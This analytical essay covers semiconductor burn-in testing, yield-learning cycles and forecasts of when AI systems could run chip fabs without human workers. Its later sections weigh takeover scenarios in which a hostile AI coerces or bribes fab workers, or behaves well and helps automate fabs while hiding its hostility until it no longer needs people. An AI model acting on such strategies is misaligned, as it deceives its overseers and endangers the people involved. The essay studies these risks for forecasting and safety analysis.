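Some chips work when they leave the fab and fail a year later, for instance because an insulating layer slowly breaks down. Fabs look for such faults by running chips hot, which speeds up many kinds of wear. A common test runs them at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The usual formula for the speed-up is

speed-up = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T₁ − 1 / T₂)]

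T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy barrier of the process that causes the wear. If E is 0.7 electronvolts and the chip normally runs at 55 °C, the speed-up is about 78, and six weeks of testing simulate almost nine years of use. If E is instead 0.5 electronvolts, the speed-up is 22 and the same test simulates only two and a half years.

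An AI can't safely shorten this test by raising the temperature, because very hot chips can fail in ways that chips in use never would. It could look for early signs of wear, such as small changes in voltage, and extrapolate from them. But that requires knowing what causes the wear, which is uncertain in a new process. If the problem turns up in the final test, fixing it takes another full pass and another six weeks, more than five months in total at 2 nm. According to an older panel discussion in Semiconductor Engineering, chip companies had been adding more tests of finished chips to catch hidden defects, which suggests that existing methods were missing some.

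### Do real nodes fit the formula?

TSMC's recent nodes roughly fit the formula. It started 7 nm production in 2018 and 5 nm in 2020, two years apart. It started 3 nm in late 2022 and 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025, three years apart. Wafer time rose from 80–85 days at 7 nm to about 120 days at 2 nm. The gap between nodes and the wafer time both grew by about half, as the formula predicts if the number of cycles stays the same.

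The match is probably partly luck. TSMC took four years to get from 28 nm to 16 nm, with a 20 nm process in between, even though wafers took only 40 to 60 days to process. Companies also start work on one node before they finish another, so the time between launches doesn't equal development time. Hutcheson (2013), in *Are the foundries slowing?*, found that research before the ramp took longer at 28 nm than at 65 or 40 nm, and about as long as at 90 nm, when the whole industry was struggling with copper wiring. The number of cycles seems to depend on how unfamiliar the process is, which the formula doesn't account for.

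Launch dates are also imprecise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, all three companies began making 2 nm-class chips in the second half of 2025 or slightly before. But Samsung's process may be a renamed 3 nm one, and Intel began production on development lines in Oregon.

Wei said that a fab takes one to two years to ramp after construction. At 120 days per pass, that allows only three to six full passes in a row. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm wafer shipments pushed into* says trial production usually starts a year before volume production, which adds about three more. Even nine passes are too few to explain how far TSMC drives down its defect density, so its engineers must be learning mostly from short loops and overlapping lots, starting new experiments every week without waiting for the old ones to finish. The illustrative 24 cycles should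 therefore be read as the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the results of the one before. No company publishes that number, so the formula is hard to disprove.

### Has AI shortened a ramp yet?

No chipmaker appears to have published a comparison of one ramp with AI and a similar one without it. The existing claims come from companies with something to sell. PDF Solutions advertises that its service can double the learning rate and so cut ramp time by half (PDF Solutions' *Increase Learning Rates by up to 2x*), but "up to" means that most customers probably see less. McKinsey reports that AI checks cut the downtime of failed machines by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure. This would help a ramp a little.

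Rapidus may provide the first test of whether AI can shorten the learning curve. James reports that the company feeds data on every wafer into AI models, which it says will speed up yield learning. According to Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, chipmakers once needed three to six months after a design was finished to reach a commercial yield. At advanced nodes they now need about a year, and Rapidus wants to get back to three to six months. At 50 days per pass, it could fit seven passes into a year, while other fabs fit three. Its reported trouble with memory cells is discouraging but may be unrelated to its AI. Because Rapidus is also changing the way wafers move, even a fast ramp wouldn't show how much the AI contributed.

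TSMC has used machine learning for years, so its recent ramps may already include some gain from it, though the company credits volume and product variety.

### The case for much larger gains

All of the above assumes that the AI has to learn the process people gave it, but it might design a better one. Each step works only within a certain range of settings, called its process window. Suppose a step fails when its result is more than three standard deviations from the target, and any failure ruins the chip. Each step then fails 0.27% of the time, and a process with 1,000 independent steps yields less than 7%. If every window were a third wider, at four standard deviations, the yield would be about 94%. Slightly wider windows can therefore remove the need for a lot of learning.

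Chipmakers have already simplified some of their processes. Allcom describes how TSMC developed N3E, a version of its 3 nm process with a wider process window, because customers found it hard to meet their targets on the original. Extreme ultraviolet lithography replaced several steps with one, and in 2017 an ASML manager predicted that it would cut cycle time at 7 nm by at least a month. An AI that understood the physics better than any team of people might find many more such simplifications. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that delays will shrink as AI improves the technology, because its developers will have a strong incentive to shorten them.

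Finding an easier process is the most promising route to a big gain, but the search also takes wafers. TSMC scheduled N3E for about a year after the original N3, when it already knew where N3 was difficult. An easier process also often gives up something such as density or speed, which customers at the leading edge pay for.

### The case for smaller gains

Some faults are so rare that a fab finds them only by making many wafers. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one wafer in 10,000, a fab must make about 30,000 wafers. A large fab does that in a month or so, but a pilot line making 1,000 a month needs two and a half years. More thinking can't shorten that wait if nobody has a reason to expect the fault.

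Many faults in fabs are one-off events. According to an old newsletter from FabTime, which specialises in cycle time, defects in modern fabs come less from the general environment than from tools that suddenly go wrong. On a Semiconductor Engineering panel, Scott Tenenbaum of SUNY Polytechnic Institute said that AI predicts predictable events well but one-off events poorly, and that one-off events can cost just as much. Current systems are far better than those he had in mind, but a fault with no precedent still has to happen once before AI can learn to prevent it. AI could then prevent it in every fab at once, so rare faults would slow the first fab much more than the tenth.

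### Changing the inputs

Each row of the table changes one assumption in the worked example and keeps the rest. The last column applies all three changes (instant thinking, half as many cycles, and 10-day short loops for half of those cycles), except where the row changes one of them.

| Assumption | Starting time | Instant thinking only | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.0 year |
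| Wafers and measurement take 120 days per long cycle | 8.5 years | 7.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Thinking takes 30 of the 60 days | 3.9 years | 2.0 years | 0.7 years |
| AI removes only a quarter of the cycles | 3.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.5 years |
| No short loops | 3.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Nine months of final tests that nothing shortens | 4.7 years | 4.0 years | 1.7 years |
| An easier process needs only six cycles | 3.9 years | 3.3 years | 0.5 years |

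Most of the results fall between a 2.4-fold and a sixfold speed-up, and only the easier process reaches an eightfold speed-up. If engineers spend half of each cycle analysing data, holding meetings and waiting for approval, quick AI alone would halve the learning time, without any better science. Fabs probably know from their own records how much of each cycle these tasks take, and publishing that figure would settle more than another forecast would.

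A new fab must also be built, which Wei says takes two to three years, with "no shortcuts". Eliminating the one- to two-year ramp that follows would save between a quarter and a half of the total time. McKinsey describes a North American project in which AI scheduling cut construction time by two months, or 10%.

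## How long AI systems would still need skilled fab workers

Faster learning alone would not end an AI's dependence on the people who build fabs, repair their tools and supply their materials. Forecasts of when AI systems could manage without those people differ by about 40 years.

### The forecasts

The most demanding target is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks this could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she expects that the AI population could probably keep growing for centuries. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and keep the electricity on. Intelligence alone would not be enough, because if people were still maintaining the power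 stations when they died, an AI might lose its electricity before it had built robots to do that work.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, where the post first appeared, Cotra predicts that the profit motive will push AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to race to automate as soon as AI can handle the work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years, partly because AI companies can take over any part of the supply chain that lags. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she sketched a timetable in which AI, probably in the early 2030s, outperforms the best experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. AI then uses human workers to build robots, and perhaps a year or two later the robots run the chip factories, repair them and gather the raw materials. She added that she was very unsure how hard the robotics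 would be.

In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He reasons from other machines that looked ready but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had reported on Starship's delivery robots, which carried lunches around a university. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of repairs, maintenance staff and thin margins. Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

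*The Silicon Leash* argues that the dependence would last at least 10 to 20 years after superintelligent AI arrives. The essay expects that arrival between 2030 and 2035, so the dependence would end between 2040 and 2055 at the earliest. It lists long lead times, including three to five years to build a fab, two to three to approve a new chemical supplier, and seven to ten to build a rare-earth processing plant. It doesn't explain how these lead to 10 or 20 years, and many of the delays could overlap. It also counts the 17 years ASML spent developing EUV lithography, but that technology has already been invented.

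The essay also argues that an AI that seized power would lose any knowledge the engineers refused to share. This fits poorly with its later claim that systems such as Amazon's automate tacit knowledge by recognising patterns.

Forethought expects AI to automate research on AI software first, then research on chips, and finally chip production, which includes everything from mining to running fabs, but it gives no date. Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Training data for chip research are harder to get because most chip researchers work outside AI companies and pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip production comes last because it also needs advanced robots, and a new fab takes years to build.

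If Forethought is right, there will be a period when AI does most research but people still run the fabs, though it might be short. In one of Forethought's scenarios, months of rapid software progress improve technology so much that chipmaking delays shrink too. In another, chipmaking limits the rate of progress, which starts slowly.

| Forecast | Clock starts | When AI could do without people |
|---|---|---|
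| Cotra | January 2026 | Possibly by 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | 2026 | Under 10% by 2046, median 2076, perhaps never |
| *The Silicon Leash* | Arrival of superintelligence, 2030–2035 | 2040 to 2055 at the earliest |
| Forethought | No date | After AI has automated software and chip research |

### Why the dates are so far apart

Cotra and Lee are forecasting the same thing, and most of the gap between their forecasts comes from their disagreement about robots. If the scale-up takes 10 to 20 years, Lee's median implies that a good enough prototype is still 30 to 40 years away. If Cotra is right that today's robot bodies mainly need better software, the scale-up has already begun.

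They also imagine different numbers of robots. Cotra speaks of millions, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, put the ceiling on humanoid production at about 500,000 a year, around 30 times current output, which implies that factories now make about 17,000 a year. If output doubled every year from there, as in an example Cotra gives, the total built would pass two million after seven years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 16. So even at this rate of growth, Lee's robots would take about as long as he says. Output would also reach Denain and Rivière's ceiling after five doublings, and would have to exceed it to keep doubling.

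Tacit knowledge matters less to this disagreement than one might expect. Lee raised it as another obstacle after discussing robots, and his date would probably change only a little if an AI knew everything TSMC's engineers know. The argument in *The Silicon Leash* depends much more on tacit knowledge.

Cotra's forecast also includes a route that might bypass both humanoids and present-day fabs. A superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. She thinks it is hard to be confident that this is very unlikely. Lee doesn't rule it out but thinks it might take decades.

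Each side also has an explanation of why the other gets things wrong. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change have seen every new technology, from television to the internet, hailed as a revolution while economic growth stayed at about 2% a year. People who expect fast change think their critics list bottlenecks that would lower peak growth but still leave it far above 2%. So neither side feels much pressure to change its view when it hears a new argument about a detail such as robot elbows.

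### If every chip worker vanished

Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could well need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Lee may be right about advanced chips. CXMT had a rival's recipe plan and experienced recruits, and still needed seven years to reach 18 nm. In Lee's scenario, the staff of ASML and the chemical companies would be gone too, so the newcomers would have to relearn how to make the tools and materials before the existing ones wore out or ran out. But decades is a long time even for a fab, since twenty years would fit about 120 consecutive 60-day learning cycles, five times as many as in the worked example for a whole new process.

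The experiment is harsher than the situation an AI would probably face, partly because only textbooks survive. If the fabs' computers survived too, the newcomers would also have the recipes, logs and maintenance notes, though not the reasons behind the settings.

The standard of success also matters, because people trying to restart the industry would want chips as good and cheap as before, whereas an AI with no competitors could accept terrible yields for a while. By the Poisson formula, a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, with 88 large AI chips of 8 cm² on each, would make about 9.5 million working chips a year at a defect density of 0.1 per cm². At 0.5 per cm², which would ruin a commercial fab, it would make about 390,000. If chips last ten years, that is still enough to keep 3.9 million of them running indefinitely. A badly run fab could therefore sustain an AI population, though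 the population would grow slowly.

AI systems could also choose easier methods. Chipmakers use EUV scanners because they are fast. Electron beams can draw finer patterns without a mask, but too slowly for chipmakers to use them in volume production. If simplicity mattered more than cost, an AI might build warehouses full of electron-beam machines, though it would still have to learn all the other steps.

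One of Cotra's two replies to Lee is that AI systems would have learned the work before the workers vanished, because it is profitable to automate what a Taiwanese fab worker does. Developers would train the systems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a reward for good results.

Lee doubted that the profit would be large, since removing the people wouldn't make a fab run dramatically faster. Salaries are a small part of a fab's cost. McKinsey's staffing figures imply that a leading-edge fab has 2,050 to 2,550 engineers and technicians. At $150,000 each, they would cost $310 million to $380 million a year, compared with $4 billion a year for a $20 billion fab written off over five years.

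Cotra answered that the profit would come from opening more fabs, because TSMC isn't expanding as fast as AI companies want. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, and suggested that the difficulty of moving expertise to America might be the main bottleneck. That difficulty supports Cotra's case more than Lee's, because a chipmaker would pay more for a copy of know-how that is harder to move.

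*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who builds AI models at a Samsung fab in the United States, suggests that the gain would be modest. The engineer imagines an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, along with capable humanoid robots, and guesses that advanced chipmaking capacity would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two or three years instead of 14%. After three years, capacity would be only 8 to 11% higher than it would otherwise have been. The main limits would be the supply of EUV machines, construction, and the time it takes to process wafers. The engineer wrote the post with a lot of help from an AI. If the guess is right, chipmakers have less reason to hurry than Cotra assumes, although 10% more advanced chips would still be worth billions of dollars.

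Developers would also need training data. Because results in a fab take weeks, they would have to rely on simulators and on records that chipmakers guard. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, pointed out that there is less incentive to train an AI on the thousands of components further up the supply chain. But Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn such jobs together, as language models did with coding, conversation and history.

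Cotra's other reply is that AI may learn well enough to work out whatever nobody taught it. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This is a strong answer where mistakes cost little and results come quickly, as when tuning a laser. It is weaker for a whole process, because the AI would have to wait for wafers after each trial, and one that stopped experimenting too early, as the deposition agents did, would do worse still. The two replies work best together, because training would cover the common jobs and leave fewer gaps to fill by slow experiment.

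### Helpful, absent and unwilling workers

Lee's experiment removes the workers completely, but they could also be present and either cooperative or hostile. The times below are rough guesses, based on earlier cases, of how long an AI would take to learn to run an existing process at a reasonable yield if it had robots or obedient people to do the manual work.

| Situation | What the AI can learn from | Rough time |
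|---|---|---|
| Workers stay and help | Records, demonstrations, corrections, answers | One to three years, during normal production |
| Workers are gone, all company records remain | Recipes, logs, notes, its own experiments | Two to ten years |
| Workers are gone, only textbooks remain | General principles, its own experiments | A decade or more |
| Workers are present but unwilling | Records, watching them, whatever some will sell | Anywhere between the times above, longer with sabotage |

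Workers who help the AI save the most time because they can say which records matter. An AI would need to practice as well as watch, as TSMC's American recruits did, but it could make suggestions to hundreds of engineers at once and learn from every correction. It would also encounter rare faults sooner. If a particular fault occurs in each chamber once in 1,000 days, an engineer who looks after 20 chambers sees it about seven times a year, while an AI that monitors 1,000 chambers sees it about once a day.

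The fab keeps making chips while the workers are there, so the AI's learning causes almost no delay. New nodes would probably be the slowest part, because each brings faults that nobody has seen. An AI that learned the 2 nm process from people would have to learn part of the next process alongside them.

If the workers were gone, the AI would have to learn by experiment what they could have told it. The time this takes could vary widely, since the learning-time examples ranged from half a year to more than eight years. The AI would also have to restart idle tools and find substitutes for suppliers that were gone too.

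*The Silicon Leash*, which considers unwilling workers, argues that even complete surveillance can't reveal the reasoning that makes an expert feel that something is wrong with a lot. That is true, but the AI may not need the reasoning. If the expert stops the lot and the cameras and sensors record what was unusual, a model can learn to stop similar lots, just as one learned to copy expert tutors without asking them anything. It can't learn this way from an expert who refuses to work at all.

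Unwilling workers can also lie, so they could be worse than absent ones. Intel took a week to find one mistyped number. A saboteur who slightly changed ten settings would leave ten changes and 45 pairs of changes to check as possible causes, and some of the damage might appear only months later. The AI could question workers separately, compare their answers with the logs and test doubtful advice on a few wafers, but these checks would take time.

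Skilled fab workers who are unwilling to help AI systems are also unlikely to stay united. According to Nikkei's figures, Chinese companies hired away about 7.5% of Taiwan's chip research engineers, and an AI with money could make similar offers.

### What fab skill is worth in a conflict

If AI systems opposed humans while still depending on them for chips, people who could run fabs could bargain with their skills. What they could ask for would depend on how much the AI would lose without them, and for how long. In the example above, a fab that loses its skilled staff makes about 9.1 million fewer chips a year. The AI would lose about 18 million chips if it took two years to relearn the process and made no progress until then, and about 180 million if it took 20 years.

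A strike by fab workers would take much longer to hurt an AI than a strike at power stations, because existing chips would keep running for years. Fab workers could threaten an AI's growth more than its survival, so their cooperation would matter most to an AI trying to grow quickly.

Competing AI systems would be under time pressure, because the one with more fabs running well could outgrow the others. Skilled workers could offer their help to the highest bidder or to the AI that treated people best. *The Cooperative Central Planning Handshake*, an earlier version of *The Silicon Leash*, similarly warns that an AI with a badly run economy would be vulnerable to rivals with better ones. It also lists sabotage of fabs and lost expertise among the costs of conflict. It concludes that any rational AI with a time horizon of more than five years would cooperate, but this follows only if the AI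 expects to depend on people for most of that time.

The workers' position also depends on how many people the AI needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and says it matters greatly whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Coercing or bribing a million people in many countries would be hard, but an AI could plausibly find a few hundred or a few thousand who would work for it out of fear or greed, or because they were on its side.

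The number of people with the right skills matters as much. Suppose an AI needs 2,500 people to run one fab, and 7.5% of those with the right skills would defect for money. It would then need a pool of about 33,000 skilled people, roughly the number of chip research engineers in Taiwan. If better robots cut the need to 100 people, a pool of about 1,300 would be enough. So the workers could lose most of their bargaining power long before the AI could do without them.

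Lee thinks the number of people the AI needs won't fall to thousands soon. Robots may do 99% of many jobs, but the remaining 1% is scattered across the world, and if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. The AI would find it harder to coerce these workers because it would have to control many places at once. But most of them would have ordinary skills that others could quickly learn. The Samsung engineer writes that quick-start programmes can train entry-level fab technicians in 8 to 10 weeks, and expects AI to take over the work of process and yield engineers. If so, scarce expertise would lose its value first, and the AI would still need many people, but could easily replace them.

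In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could keep it going without people, however badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Before chipmaking reaches adequacy, its workers can offer an AI long-term survival. Between adequacy and supremacy they can offer only extra chips, and after supremacy they can offer nothing. Cotra points out that it would be hard to notice when an industry passed adequacy, because nobody would run it without people as soon as that became barely possible. Neither side in a conflict would then know how strong its position was.

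### How teaching uses it up

Engineers lose bargaining power whenever they teach an AI or let it record their work, because they can't take the knowledge back. An AI that promised to protect them would have less reason to keep its promise once it had learned what they know. Engineers would do better to do the work themselves instead of teaching it, and to ask for something in return as they went along. But the AI could also learn from their work if cameras and sensors recorded it.

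Skilled workers can most easily lose the advantage they get from what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which someone could write down but hasn't. If 50 engineers know that a chamber needs six dummy wafers instead of four, once one engineer reveals this, the other 49 lose their advantage. Each engineer can gain by selling the knowledge first, even though the group would gain by waiting. TSMC's staff are already writing some of it down, and Samsung's plans for maintenance robots require the same.

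Skilled workers regain some of their advantage with each new node, because developing it creates know-how that nobody had before. As long as people develop new processes, they will know things that the AI doesn't. If AI develops a new process and robots run the wafers, the know-how builds up in the AI's own records from the start, and people have none of it to withhold.

Fab owners may have more power than the workers. Forethought expects that if AI progress depends on better chips as well as software, companies that control the semiconductor supply chain will gain influence, along with countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If progress depends on building many more fabs, power would spread further, including to China and the Gulf states.

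### Automation before any conflict

Workers could bargain this way only if a conflict came while AI still needed their skills. AI companies and chipmakers may automate the fabs long before any conflict, for ordinary profit and with the workers' paid help. A hostile AI would then not have to extract the engineers' knowledge, because they would already have taught it to AI systems.

A hostile AI that understood its dependence would also have a reason to wait. It could behave well, help automate the fabs and show its hostility only when it no longer needed anyone. The workers' skill would then delay a conflict without preventing it. The delay could still be useful if people used it to detect the problem, but they would have to know that the danger was growing as the fabs became more automated. Cotra warns against taking any comfort from dependence, since AI systems could plausibly take control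 of the world while people still did key physical jobs for them.

Early automation is less certain than this objection suggests. AI companies want automated fabs most, but most of the know-how belongs to TSMC, whose value depends on nobody else having it. TSMC can automate its own fabs without giving an AI company its records. An AI company that wanted its own fabs would need several years to build and ramp them, and would need people who know how to do it. Even if TSMC fully automated its fabs, its suppliers would still have to be automated.

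Davidson and Hadshar expect the period when AI directs human workers to be followed by robot factories that could copy themselves about once a year. Until those factories existed, AI would depend on more manual workers than ever, but on fewer experts. If a conflict came then, people could withhold their labour, but fab skill would have little special importance.

### What would change their minds

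Cotra and Lee both named things to watch over the next two or three years, and the Samsung engineer listed others.

| Measurement | Who would watch it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of robot hands over time | Cotra | No agreed measure |
| Humanoids made per year | Cotra and Lee | About 17,000 |
| Cost of a humanoid | Lee | $13,500 for a child-sized one |
| How long robots run between repairs | Lee | Apparently no independent figures |
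| General-purpose robot software | Cotra | Demonstrations, but no published results from chamber maintenance |
| Tasks people still do at TSMC and power plants | Cotra | Staff totals, but no list of tasks |
| Yield predicted without real wafers | Samsung engineer | Simulators still need wafers to calibrate them |
| EUV machines made per year | Samsung engineer | Would have to rise from about 65 to over 200 within two years |

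The prices come from AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, which adds that Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized robot for $20,000. It calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out repairs, which are Lee's main concern. A robot that ran for only a week between factory repairs would be expensive to use however low its purchase price. So far the prices support Cotra's forecast, but Lee's objection remains unanswered because there are no reliability figures.

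Cotra asks whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody knows how, it is much harder to predict when such a hand will exist. She would move her forecast later if general-purpose robot software stagnated over the next couple of years.

Lee and Cotra would sometimes interpret the same news differently. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, so rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people remain essential. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the work as evidence that people were becoming less necessary. Dextro and Spot, the robots already in routine use in fabs, fit Lee's picture. The humanoids planned at GlobalFoundries and STMicroelectronics will test whether humanoids can take over more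 of the remaining work.

Cotra wants a map of which tasks in the AI supply chain still need a person, but nobody seems to have made one. As a simple substitute, chipmakers could publish how many technicians they employ per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. McKinsey's estimates imply between 27 and 48, with the lower figure for larger fabs. If that number falls by half in a few years, robots are taking over the maintenance. If it stays the same while the number of engineers falls, AI is replacing expertise first, and fabs will still need people, but not the ones who are hardest to train.
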